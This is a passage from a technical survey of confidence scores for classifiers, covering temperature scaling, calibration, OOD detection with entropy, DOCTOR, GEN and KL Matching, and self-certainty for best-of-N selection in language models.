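pₖ(T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Dividing the logits by a temperature T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1. For the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 changes the vector from (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) to (0.51, 0.31, 0.19), and a temperature of 0.5 changes it to (0.87, 0.12, 0.02). Temperatures above 1 lower the confidence and those below 1 raise it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change.

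Minimising the log loss on held-out labelled inputs gives T. Guo and colleagues measured the result with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sorted predictions into bins by top-class probability, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also tried *matrix scaling*, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant to each. It raised the same network's ECE to 25.5% because its thousands of parameters overfitted a small held-out set.

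A single temperature can correct a lot, but it can only make all the vectors sharper or all of them flatter. A low ECE does not show that the vectors are right either, because each bin mixes vectors of every shape; the two-vector example has an ECE of exactly zero.

### Recalibration can reorder the predictions

Temperature scaling can affect error detection, even though it only stretches or squeezes the logits. *GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023), which proposes the generalized entropy score, says in passing that monotone transformations of the logits should leave the AUROC of the top-class probability, the maximum logit and the energy score unaffected in OOD detection. This is wrong for the top-class probability and the energy score, although the generalized entropy score does not depend on the claim.

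Take two photographs with the vectors (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.45, 0.275, 0.275). The first has the higher top-class probability. A temperature of 0.5 squares every entry and rescales:

- 0.2500 / (0.2500 + 0.2401 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.51
- 0.2025 / (0.2025 + 0.0756 + 0.0756) ≈ 0.57

Now the second photograph has the higher top-class probability. Dividing by T preserves the order of the logits within each vector, but AUROC depends on the order of the top-class probabilities across inputs.

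The two photographs can change places because temperature changes how much each logit gap counts. Let gⱼ be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of another class j. The top-class probability is then 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ/T)), where the sum runs over the other classes. At a very low temperature, the smallest gap dominates the sum, so the ranking depends on the ratio between the two largest probabilities. The second photograph ranks higher because its ratio is 1.64, compared with 1.02 for the first. At a very high temperature, all the gaps count equally, so the ranking depends on how far the largest logit lies above the average logit, and the first photograph ranks higher. With three or more classes, the top-class probability after temperature scaling is therefore itself a full-vector score of the original vector.

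With two classes, there is only one gap between logits, so changing T cannot change how the largest probability ranks inputs. Ranking by the maximum logit is also unaffected, with any number of classes, because every input's largest logit is divided by the same number. Changing T can, however, reorder inputs ranked by energy score. Suppose the first photograph's logits are the logarithms of its probabilities, and the second's are the logarithms of its own probabilities, each plus 0.1. Their negative energies are then 0 and 0.10, but a temperature of 0.5 changes them to −0.71 and −0.84, which reverses the order.

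Reordering can also help. If all the errors on the first of the two vectors tied at 0.7 belong to its second class, minimising the log loss gives a temperature of about 0.90, which moves the top-class probabilities to 0.72 and 0.73. These are poor estimates of the true rates, 60% and 80%, but they are in the right order, so the AUROC rises from 50% to 62%. A temperature of 2 would have given 0.60 and 0.52, in the wrong order.

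In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), rescaling the logits of trained networks with a temperature of about 15 lowered the AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones from 0.841 to 0.789, averaged over ten training runs. The AUROC fell steeply between temperatures of 1 and 10 and then levelled off, which fits the formula, since the ranking approaches a fixed order as the temperature rises. Calibration usually uses temperatures much closer to 1, which should reorder far fewer pairs. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that monotone calibration rarely alters the ranking. They also cite conflicting earlier results. One group argued that calibration may make it harder to choose which predictions to reject, and another found that temperature scaling can make it easier. Both are possible if changing the temperature sometimes moves errors up the ranking and sometimes down.

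A comparison therefore has to state whether it used the top-class probability from before or after temperature scaling. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports results for accepting and rejecting predictions both before and after scaling, because scaling may change how predictions rank by confidence. If entropy beats the raw top-class probability but only ties with the scaled one, fitting a single number, the temperature, would have worked as well as using entropy.

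### Calibration with hundreds or thousands of classes

A common way to calibrate a classifier with many classes is to calibrate each class k separately, treating the true class as either k or not k. But with 25,000 held-out ImageNet photographs and a thousand classes, each class has only 25 positive examples. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* proposes fitting a single function that uses the top-class probability to estimate whether the prediction is correct. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, the same photographs then provide 20,000 positive examples and 5,000 negative ones.

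The improvement in ECE can be large. On a version of ImageNet with 10,450 classes, temperature scaling, the standard remedy, raised one vision transformer's ECE from 6.3% to 8.9%. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, gave 7.9% when applied class by class and 0.12% when applied to the single question.

None of this necessarily improves error detection. A function of the top-class probability alone cannot separate inputs that have the same top-class probability, so in the two-vector example its AUROC would stay at 50%. If the function never decreases, it also cannot reverse the order of any two inputs. Histogram binning can lose part of the ranking because it gives every prediction in a bin the same confidence. The same work therefore recommends temperature scaling or isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, for ranking predictions.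 *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) refines the top-class approach by placing confidences on a quantile scale, so that the range where most predictions fall does not dominate the assessment of calibration error. The method still aims to match a single number to accuracy.

Work on full calibration has also progressed. Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. They scored each method by how much it reduced the *Brier score*, the squared distance between the probability vector and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The Brier score penalises methods that improve calibration by discarding information. Histogram binning did well on ECE but worsened the Brier score in many experiments.

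The best method for more than two classes was structured matrix scaling, a modified version of the matrix scaling that had failed badly in 2017. It has as many parameters as the original, K(K + 1) for K classes, but penalises large corrections according to the number of classes and held-out examples. In the 20 image experiments with several classes, it beat close to 95% of the other methods on average, while the uncalibrated classifier beat fewer than 20%. Ordinary matrix scaling still barely improved on temperature scaling.

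This is some of the best evidence that the assumption of full calibration fails in practice, even after temperature scaling. If one temperature were enough to calibrate the whole vector, a matrix could not improve on it. Full-vector scores could therefore improve error detection, but we can't tell from this result by how much. The Brier score also improves with better probabilities for classes that the classifier did not predict, and correcting those may leave the ranking of errors unchanged. Berta and colleagues warn that their order of methods could differ for top-class calibration. Only direct comparisons with calibrated confidence can measure the gain.

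### Why the argument does not carry over to OOD detection

Full calibration constrains the classifier's probability vectors only on familiar inputs, so it cannot determine which score best detects unfamiliar ones, such as a wolf, a bicycle or television static.

Like the ideal OOD score for inputs described earlier, the best score that one can compute from the vector is a ratio. It is how often the vector occurs among OOD inputs divided by how often it occurs among familiar ones. The proof is that flagging a vector catches all the OOD inputs that produce it and causes a false alarm for all the familiar inputs that produce it. If the number of false alarms is limited, one should therefore start with the vectors that have the highest ratio, because they catch the most OOD inputs per false alarm.

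Suppose that a cat–dog–truck classifier is fully calibrated and produces only three vectors. The table gives the share of inputs with each vector, for familiar photographs and for three invented kinds of OOD input:

| | Familiar | Static | Wolves | Toy cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 70% | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) | 20% | 20% | 60% | 8% |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 10% | 70% | 10% | 2% |
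| AUROC of top-class probability | | 86% | 68% | 40% |
| Best possible AUROC | | 86% | 72% | 60% |

For static, the ratio rises as the top-class probability falls, so the top-class probability is the best possible score. For wolves, the middle vector has the highest ratio, 60/20 = 3, compared with 1 for the least confident vector. For toy cats, the most confident vector has the highest ratio, and the top-class probability is worse than guessing. Only the unfamiliar inputs differ between the three columns; the classifier, its calibration and the best score for detecting errors are the same.

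Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive one rule that covers both tasks. It is optimal to reject an input x when

(1 − a − b) · (1 − m(x)) + b · P_out(x)/P_in(x) > a

Here m(x) is the true probability of the most likely class, a is the penalty for rejecting a familiar input, and b is the penalty for accepting an OOD one. P_out and P_in are the densities of x among OOD and familiar inputs. If b is 0, the ratio disappears and the rule becomes Chow's. If a and b add up to 1, the term for errors disappears and only the ratio is left. Rejecting both errors and OOD inputs requires both terms, and the rule can then reject an input with m(x) close to 1 if the ratio is high enough.

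They also show that the top-class probability can fail even when the OOD inputs come from a class closely related to the familiar ones. Suppose a classifier has learned only cats and dogs, and an image, given its pixels, has a 5% chance of being a cat, a 45% chance of being a dog and a 50% chance of being a wolf. Even a perfect cat–dog classifier outputs the cat and dog probabilities divided by their total, which gives (0.1, 0.9). It outputs the same vector for an image with a 10% chance of being a cat and a 90% chance of being a dog. The division removes the only difference between the two images, so no score computed from the vector can separate them.

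In most applications, nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will turn up, so the numerator of the ratio has to be a guess. If OOD vectors were spread evenly over the simplex, the numerator would be constant, and the best score would be the vector's unusualness among familiar inputs, which is the density reference described earlier. But real OOD vectors are not spread evenly. The MNIST classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel was so confident about random noise that many of the noise images must have had vectors near the corners of the simplex, where the vectors of ordinary digits also lie.

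## Scores from how spread out the vector is

The simplest full-vector scores measure how spread out the probabilities are. They can be computed from the vector alone, without held-out data or labels. They are all permutation-invariant, so a vector split between cat and dog gets the same score as one split between cat and truck if the probability values are the same.

### Four formulas and two vectors

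Let p₁ be the largest entry of the vector, p₂ the second largest, and so on down to p_K. The four scores are:

- *margin*: p₁ − p₂
- *entropy*: −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ
- *DOCTOR*: (1 − Σ pⱼ²) / Σ pⱼ²
- *GEN*: Σ pⱼ^g (1 − pⱼ)^g, summed over the M largest entries, with g between 0 and 1

A large value indicates uncertainty for every score except the margin, where it indicates certainty. The third score, from *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021), is Gini impurity divided by one minus Gini impurity, so it ranks inputs exactly as Gini impurity does. GEN is the generalized entropy of Liu and colleagues without its leading minus sign.

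Suppose a classifier with eleven classes gives two photographs a top-class probability of 0.90. For the first photograph, one other class has the remaining 0.10. For the second, the other ten classes have 0.01 each.

| Score | One rival with 0.10 | Ten rivals with 0.01 | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.90 | 0.90 | tie |
| Margin | 0.80 | 0.89 | first |
| DOCTOR | 0.220 | 0.233 | second |
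| Entropy | 0.33 | 0.56 | second |
| GEN, g = 0.1, all classes | 1.57 | 7.09 | second |
| GEN, g = 0.1, M = 2 | 1.57 | 1.42 | first |

The scores disagree about which photograph is more doubtful, and the mathematics doesn't settle the question. Yona, Feder and Laish (2022), in *Useful Confidence Measures*, give almost the same example and suggest that the first vector deserves more confidence because the model is choosing between only two options. One could equally argue that the second deserves more, because a single strong rival is more likely to be the right answer than any of ten weak ones. If the probabilities are accurate, both predictions have a 10% chance of being wrong, however the remaining probability is spread.

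DOCTOR barely separates the two photographs because squaring leaves small entries with almost no effect on the score. With a top-class probability of 0.90, Gini impurity must lie between 0.18 and 0.19, however many classes there are. If the top-class probability is below about 0.894, Gini impurity is above 0.19. At this level of confidence, DOCTOR can therefore rank two predictions differently from top-class probability only if their top-class probabilities are within about 0.006 of each other.

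Entropy is tied much less closely to the largest probability. With a thousand classes, a vector that has 0.90 on one class and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 has an entropy of 1.02. A vector split equally between two classes has a lower entropy, 0.69, even though its prediction should be wrong five times as often.

### Why negated entropy is a distance from the uniform vector

The KL divergence from the uniform vector is ln K minus the entropy. The same relation holds for a large family of scores, and Liu and colleagues use it to justify GEN.

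Let G be a smooth concave function on the simplex, such as entropy. A plane that touches the graph of G at a point q lies on or above the graph everywhere else. Its height above the graph at another point p is a measure of how far p is from q, called the *Bregman divergence*:

D(p, q) = G(q) + (p − q) · ∇G(q) − G(p)

Now let q be the uniform vector u. If G treats all classes alike, its slope at u is the same in every class's direction. The entries of p and of u both sum to 1, so the entries of p − u sum to 0, and multiplying them all by the same slope and adding up gives 0. The middle term disappears, which leaves

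D(p, u) = G(u) − G(p)

G(u) is a constant, so ranking inputs by negated G is the same as ranking them by distance from the uniform vector. This distance is the KL divergence when G is Shannon entropy, and the squared Euclidean distance, Σ pⱼ² − 1/K, when G is Gini impurity. The same holds for GEN if the sum includes every class, because p^g (1 − p)^g is concave for any g between 0 and 1.

With a cut-off, this interpretation no longer holds exactly. With a thousand classes, g = 0.1 and M = 100, the uniform vector scores 50, but a vector that divides its probability equally among only 100 classes scores 63. The truncated score therefore does not rank the uniform vector as the most uncertain.

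### Small exponents and the cut-off

A small g makes GEN very sensitive to tiny probabilities. An entry of 0.01 adds 0.046 to the entropy, while an entry of 0.0001 adds only 0.0009, fifty times less. With g = 0.1, the same two entries add 0.63 and 0.40 to GEN. As g approaches 0, every entry above zero adds almost 1, so the score approaches the number of classes.

Liu and colleagues wanted this sensitivity. Common training losses push the vector for each training image towards a corner of the simplex, so the team expected vectors for familiar inputs to land very close to a corner and those for OOD inputs slightly further away. A small g magnifies that difference.

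GEN also magnifies noise. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the nine zeros in the first photograph's vector would be very small numbers. GEN over all classes would be 2.7 instead of 1.57 if each were one in a billion, and 3.8 if each were one in a million. In either case, those nine classes together hold less than 0.001% of the probability, and the entropy changes by at most about 0.0001.

The problem grows with the number of classes. If 900 of a thousand classes each have a probability of one in a million, together they add 226 to GEN, or 180 if each probability is ten times smaller. The hundred largest entries add at most 63 in total, when each is 0.01. Without a cut-off, fluctuations among classes with negligible probability can therefore outweigh the entries that matter. Summing only the M largest entries removes this effect.

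The value of M also affects the ranking. In the eleven-class example, GEN with M = 2 ranks the first photograph as more uncertain, as the margin does. With M = 3, the second photograph scores 2.05 and ranks as more uncertain.

### Tests on classification errors

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the earliest test of this idea in a footnote, where they found that divergence from the uniform vector behaved much like the top-class probability. They published no figures for it and kept the simpler top-class probability as their baseline.

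Granese and colleagues looked for a theoretical reason to use the whole vector. They define ĝ as Σ pⱼ², the chance that two labels drawn at random from the vector agree. They prove that the true chance of an error lies between 1 − √ĝ − Δ and 1 − ĝ + Δ, where Δ grows with the KL divergence between the true class probabilities and the classifier's. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, Δ is 0, and the bounds for the first photograph are 9.4% and 18%. But the top-class probability then gives the exact chance of an error, 10%, so the theorem shows that Gini impurity is a reasonable stand-in but not that it is better than the top-class probability.

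They tested DOCTOR on error detection with pretrained image classifiers. In one setting, they used only the probability vector. In the other, they could also use the network's gradients, and they altered each image very slightly along the gradient of the score before computing it. These are the AUROCs:

| Dataset | Top-class probability | DOCTOR | Top-class version, altered image | DOCTOR, altered image |
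|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 88.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 84.9 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 86.1 |
| House numbers | 92.3 | 92.3 | 92.8 | 93.0 |

Using the vector alone, DOCTOR gained between 0 and 0.2 points, which is about what one would expect from a score that can hardly reorder confident predictions. It gained more when the images were altered. The top-class version, which also used a temperature of 1.5, achieved about half of these larger gains, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on the smaller entries. On CIFAR-10, at the threshold that catches 95% of the errors, altering the images reduced the share of correct predictions that DOCTOR rejected from 17.9% to 13.9%. The researchers had no separate validation data and chose settings that gave good results on average across the test datasets, so the gains may be somewhat smaller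 elsewhere.

On text, DOCTOR had higher AUROCs than top-class probability for reviews of fashion products (89.7 against 87.4), software (68.8 against 67.3) and films (84.4 against 83.7). These gaps are not reliable evidence that DOCTOR is better, because the two AUROCs for films should be equal. The film reviews have only two classes, positive and negative, so Gini impurity and top-class probability must rank them identically.

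The results for the second version of DOCTOR, (1 − p₁)/p₁, are similarly inconsistent. This score depends only on the top-class probability and should have the same AUROC as that probability, but the published value for CIFAR-10 is 68.5 instead of 93.8. The most likely explanation is that the range of thresholds used to trace each curve was too narrow for some scores. Whatever the cause, the image results are more reliable, and they show almost no gain.

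Yona and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the inputs differed from those seen in training. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text, then tested it on reviews by reviewers who did not appear in the training data. They call these reviews out-of-distribution, but each still has a correct rating from one to five stars, so the task is closer to error detection.

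They compared top-class probability, margin and entropy for three versions of the model. One had ordinary training, and the other two used IRM and GroupDRO, methods meant to help models cope with such changes. They divided entropy by its maximum and reversed it, so that 1 means certain and 0 means a uniform vector. The table gives the calibration errors before and after temperature scaling:

| Training | Top-class probability | Margin | Entropy |
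|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.7 → 2.0 | 10.7 → 10.4 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| IRM | 17.1 → 2.7 | 12.8 → 7.2 | 8.3 → 2.1 |
| GroupDRO | 5.7 → 1.9 | 15.9 → 13.8 | 4.9 → 2.6 |

Before temperature scaling, entropy has a much lower calibration error than top-class probability, but this does not necessarily mean it ranks predictions better. For five classes, the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0) has a rescaled entropy of 0.80. If an overconfident model is right 80% of the time when it outputs this vector, the rescaled entropy happens to match its accuracy, while the top-class probability of 0.9 is too high. Much of entropy's advantage could therefore come from its lower values, and most of that advantage disappeared after temperature scaling.

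The margin has the opposite problem of being too low. For (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0), it is only 0.2, although the prediction should be right 60% of the time. Yona and colleagues searched for a separate temperature for each score, but no temperature they tried brought the margin close to the actual accuracy. A variant that subtracts the average of the second and third entries did somewhat better but was still much worse than entropy.

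They also measured *sharpness*, which is how much the error rate varies between groups of predictions with different confidence. They used groups of equal size, so sharpness depends only on how a score orders the reviews, which makes it more relevant to error detection than calibration is. After temperature scaling, entropy was at least as sharp as the top-class probability for all three models. It was better on both measures with ordinary training and with IRM, but with GroupDRO it was sharper and slightly less well calibrated. This is modest evidence that entropy can help when the inputs have shifted, because it comes from one dataset and one small model and does not include AUROCs.

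### GEN on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues tested GEN on OOD detection, using six image classifiers with the thousand classes of ImageNet. Three were convolutional networks (BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50-D) and three were transformers (ViT, DeiT and Swin). The OOD images came from four collections:

- OpenImage-O, 17,632 varied photographs selected by hand because they show none of the thousand classes
- Textures, 5,160 images of surfaces and patterns
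- iNaturalist, 10,000 photographs of species that ImageNet does not cover
- ImageNet-O, 2,000 photographs of other objects on which ImageNet classifiers do especially badly

These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six classifiers:

| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 86.6 | 82.6 | 90.5 | 66.6 | 81.6 |
| Maximum logit | 86.3 | 82.6 | 89.8 | 68.8 | 81.9 |
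| Energy | 83.9 | 80.5 | 86.9 | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| Entropy | 87.9 | 84.0 | 91.5 | 69.0 | 83.1 |
| GEN | 89.8 | 86.2 | 93.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 |

(The published average for entropy on OpenImage-O is 82.0, but the results for the six classifiers average to 87.9.)

GEN had the highest average on all four collections. The paper's abstract claims an average improvement of at least 3.5% over other methods that need no training data. This is true for the maximum logit, the energy score and ODIN, an older method that adjusts the temperature and perturbs the image. The gain over entropy, however, was only 2.6 points. Entropy alone achieves more than a third of GEN's gain over top-class probability.

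The improvement was less impressive at a fixed threshold. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, GEN also accepted 54.5% of the OOD images on average, compared with 57.6% for entropy and 61.5% for top-class probability. On ImageNet-O, GEN did worse than the energy score, accepting 77.8% of the images compared with 74.0%.

The results also depended on the classifier:

| Classifier | Top-class probability | Energy | Entropy | GEN |
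|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.0 | 77.4 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| RepVGG | 78.0 | 76.3 | 79.0 | 81.3 |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0 | 71.3 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
| DeiT | 79.4 | 72.8 | 80.6 | 84.6 |
| Swin | 87.6 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.5 |
| ViT | 89.3 | 94.9 | 91.9 | 94.3 |

For ViT, the overall level of the logits seems to have helped slightly, since the energy score and the maximum logit both beat GEN. GEN, which ignores that level, did better than both on the other five classifiers, by more than ten points for ResNet-50-D and DeiT. Methods that also use the network's internal features and training data did better still. One of them, ViM, averaged 90.5, and multiplying GEN by a feature-based score gave 90.6.

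All the main results use an exponent g of 0.1 and a cut-off M of 100. Liu and colleagues chose these values after trying exponents from 0.1 to 0.9 and cut-offs from 2 to 1,000. Lower exponents did better on average. Including more than about 100 classes made detection worse for most classifiers, though not for ViT. The energy score also improved for every classifier except ViT when they computed it from only the largest logits. The smallest logits seem to add noise to other scores too, and part of GEN's advantage may come from leaving them out.

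They made these choices using the same four OOD collections as in the tables, which they acknowledge is unsuitable for real applications. So they also tested GEN, with the settings unchanged, on two collections of scenes they had not used to make the choices, SUN and Places. GEN still came first among the scores that need no training data, but its gain over top-class probability shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8, with an average AUROC of 83.9 compared with 83.1. GEN may be less suited to scenes, but the smaller gain is the better guide to what an engineer could expect on a new kind of OOD input. They did not report entropy on these two collections, so it is unclear whether GEN still outperformed it.

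For Swin, dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 raised the AUROC of the top-class probability from 87.6 to 88.5, almost half of the gain from using entropy instead and about a quarter of the gain from using GEN. The top-class probability did not match either score at any of the five temperatures tested.

### Why GEN gained more than entropy

On ImageNet, entropy beat top-class probability for all 24 combinations of classifier and OOD collection, by 1.5 points on average. It is not fully clear why earlier tests found so little benefit, but they differed from this one in both the task and the number of classes.

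DOCTOR was tested on detecting errors on familiar images, where a well-calibrated top-class probability is hard to beat. Its formula also can't rank inputs very differently from the way that probability ranks them. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested OOD detection, but their image classifiers had at most a hundred classes. With a thousand classes, two vectors can have the same top-class probability and very different tails.

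Those tails plausibly reflect how familiar the input is. A familiar photograph of a dog that could be either of two similar breeds should produce two large entries and little else. A photograph of an object outside the thousand classes may look slightly like dozens of them and so produce many small entries. The first pattern is more likely to indicate a misclassification, and the second an OOD input. A score that assigns lower confidence to many small entries than to one large rival therefore suits OOD detection but not error detection. This explanation fits the results, though Liu and colleagues did not test it directly.

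GEN takes this much further than entropy does. With g = 0.1 and M = 100, the top class's term in GEN rises only from 0.63 to 0.87 as its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.50, while the whole sum can reach 63. GEN with these settings therefore depends little on the top-class probability and mainly measures how many of the next 99 classes have more than a negligible probability. If the top class has probability 0.90 and one other class has the remaining 0.10, GEN is 1.6. If 99 classes share the 0.10 equally, GEN is 50. The entropies of the same two vectors are 0.33 and 0.78.

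This also suggests that GEN will fail when the tail looks similar for familiar and OOD inputs, which depends on how the classifier was trained. GEN is also poorly suited to detecting errors in well-calibrated classifiers, because it gives little weight to the top probability, the entry that matters most for that task.

### Self-certainty in language models

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it outputs a probability vector over its vocabulary, which often has more than a hundred thousand tokens. An answer of 500 tokens therefore comes with 500 probability vectors. People have begun to use the shape of these vectors to score answers in *best-of-N selection*, where the model answers the same question N times and the answer with the best score is kept.

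The simplest such score is the average log probability of the tokens the model actually wrote, which uses one entry from each vector. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed using the whole vector. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the *self-certainty* of one vector is

−(1/V) Σ ln(V pⱼ)

and the self-certainty of an answer is the average over its tokens. This is the KL divergence between the uniform vector and p, with the uniform vector first. Negated entropy corresponds to the divergence with p first, and the order makes a big difference. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so the likeliest tokens dominate. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, so it depends mainly on how thoroughly the model has ruled out the tokens it would never write.

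In the eleven-class example, the vector with ten entries of 0.01 has a self-certainty of 1.8. The vector with a single rival has an infinite self-certainty if its other nine entries are exactly 0, 9.1 if they are one in a million each, and 14.8 if they are one in a billion each.

Self-certainty equals the gap between the largest logit and the average logit, minus both ln p₁ and ln V. When the top token's probability p₁ is close to 1, ln p₁ is close to 0, so self-certainty depends almost entirely on the gap. The same gap determines how top-class probability ranks inputs at a very high temperature. Self-certainty is also closely related to GEN. For very small g, p^g is approximately 1 + g ln p, so GEN without a cut-off ranks vectors mainly by the sum of their log probabilities. Self-certainty uses the same sum with the sign reversed.

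Self-certainty works with the entire tail included, which is surprising because GEN needed to cut it off. Averaging over a hundred thousand tokens and hundreds of steps may smooth out the noise. *SCATR* (2026) describes a standard measure of token confidence that does use a cut-off, averaging the negative log probabilities of only the most likely tokens (ten in its experiments). The paper also considers the margin between the two most likely tokens.

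Kang and colleagues compared several scores using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on recent mathematics problems from the LiveBench benchmark. With 16 or more answers to choose from, scores that used the whole vector generally selected better answers than average log probability did. Only self-certainty kept improving up to 64 answers, while the others, including negated entropy and Gini impurity, levelled off or declined after 16. They present this comparison as a chart, without exact numbers.

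They suggest that length is part of the reason, because the other scores tended to rise with the length of the answer, while self-certainty did not. They also found that average log probability favours responses with no usable answer, such as repetitive ones. That cannot explain the LiveBench result, because they had removed such responses before the comparison.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks. The last column combines self-certainty with a majority vote, giving more votes to answers that rank higher:

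| Benchmark and number of answers | First usable answer | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math, 32 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), 64 | 82.1 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| MATH (competition problems), 64 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code outputs), 64 | 42.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 50.9 |

Choosing by self-certainty is clearly better than taking the first answer, but choosing the most common answer is better still. In the last column, the answer ranked r gets (N − r + 1)^1.2 votes, which raised the average over all benchmarks and sample sizes from 56.2% to 56.5%. That exponent had the best average of the four tried on these same benchmarks, so the gain may be slightly overstated. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing code, where every answer is different and a majority vote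 is impossible. There it beat the model's single most likely answer.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares self-certainty with the log probability of the most likely token. Averaged over 15 settings, the AUROC for telling right from wrong answers to the same question was 61.5% for self-certainty and 52.8% for the most likely token. Using the whole vector clearly helps here, but 61.5% is not much better than guessing, and best-of-N selection depends on comparing answers to the same question. Both scores did better at comparing different questions, reaching 73.3% and 65.9% respectively on a similar measure.

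With only the last 1,000 tokens of each answer, the results for comparing answers to the same question were 62.6% and 58.5%, so more than half of the advantage disappeared. With only the first 1,000 tokens, the results for comparing across questions were 71.7% and 70.9%. A fixed window removes most of the differences in length between answers, so some of self-certainty's advantage on full answers may come from how each score responds to length.

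*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) raises the same concern about DeepConf, a method that discards answers containing stretches of low token confidence. Shorter chains of reasoning are more often correct, and the paper concludes that, on the answers it examined, much of what this filtering detects is length, which can be measured without any probabilities.

*Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) raises a different objection, that these scores mostly reflect how fluent each sentence is. If the scores detected sound reasoning, they should get worse at selecting correct answers when the reasoning is disrupted. Kim and Kim took ten answers to each question from three small models and computed self-certainty, entropy and average log probability after disrupting the reasoning in several ways, such as hiding earlier steps from the model while it scored a later one, or putting the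 steps in random order. They also tried a much weaker model as the scorer. The scores generally selected correct answers almost as often as before.

The paper's text and tables give different sizes for the changes, and some individual benchmarks show substantial drops. A small drop is also weak evidence about what a score measures if the score selected hardly better than chance to begin with, because breaking up the reasoning could not make it much worse. Still, the result makes it hard to read high self-certainty as evidence that the model has checked its argument.

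*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) applies self-certainty to each reasoning step instead of the finished answer. The model generates several possible next steps and keeps the one with the highest self-certainty. With Qwen and Llama models and two to eight samples, this equalled or beat majority voting in several cases with a similar amount of computation.

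Kang and colleagues also tried replacing the uniform vector with the token frequencies in answers they generated to the MATH training questions, and measured the divergence from those. With 64 answers per question, accuracy rose slightly on MATH, from 56.5% to 56.8%, but fell on GSM8K, from 88.6% to 86.4%. They attribute the drop to the difference between the two sets of questions. The uniform vector is a less realistic reference, since no model writes tokens uniformly at random, but it does not depend on the data collected.

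## Scores from the distance to each class's typical vector

Scores based on spread treat a spread-out vector as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that this can be a mistake on ImageNet, where many classes look alike, so familiar photographs often produce spread-out vectors too. For example, a classifier may give an ordinary photograph of a husky 60% "husky" and 40% "malamute".

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) measured how quickly the top-class probability gets worse at detecting OOD images as classes are added. They trained the same type of network on between 50 and 1,000 ImageNet classes and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The share of OOD images accepted rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with 1,000. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because adding classes also gives each OOD image more classes to resemble.

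Hendrycks and colleagues tried two ways to avoid low confidence scores when similar classes split the probability. The first uses the maximum logit as the score. If "husky" and "malamute" both have a logit of 10, each gets at most half of the probability, but the maximum logit is still 10. The second, KL Matching, compares the predicted probabilities with the vectors typical of each predicted class, so a split between husky and malamute can count as normal.

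### How KL Matching scores a vector

KL Matching averages the held-out vectors for each predicted class k into a template, dₖ, and scores a new vector p by its smallest KL divergence, Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/dₖⱼ), from any template. A class that the classifier never predicts on the held-out data has no template.

The new vector comes first in the divergence and the template second, and the order matters a great deal. Suppose the template for "husky", over (husky, malamute, teapot), is (0.600, 0.399, 0.001), and no other template is closer to any of these three vectors:

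| New vector | New vector first (KL Matching) | Template first |
|---|---|---|
| (0.700, 0.299, 0.001) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| almost 1 for husky, one in a million for each of the others | 0.51 | 4.85 |

When the new vector is the first argument, each class's term is weighted by its new probability. Probability in an unexpected place, such as 10% on "teapot", therefore raises the score a lot, while probability missing from an expected place raises it little. When the template is the first argument, missing probability raises the score most, so an unmistakable husky would get a very high score because it lacks the usual 40% on "malamute".

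KL Matching limits this problem but doesn't remove it. A vector with all its probability on class k has a divergence of −ln dₖₖ from that class's template, where dₖₖ is the average confidence of the held-out predictions of k. The divergence is 0.51 for the husky template and 0.05 for a class whose average confidence is 0.95. The clear husky still ranks as more unusual than the photograph with 10% on "teapot".

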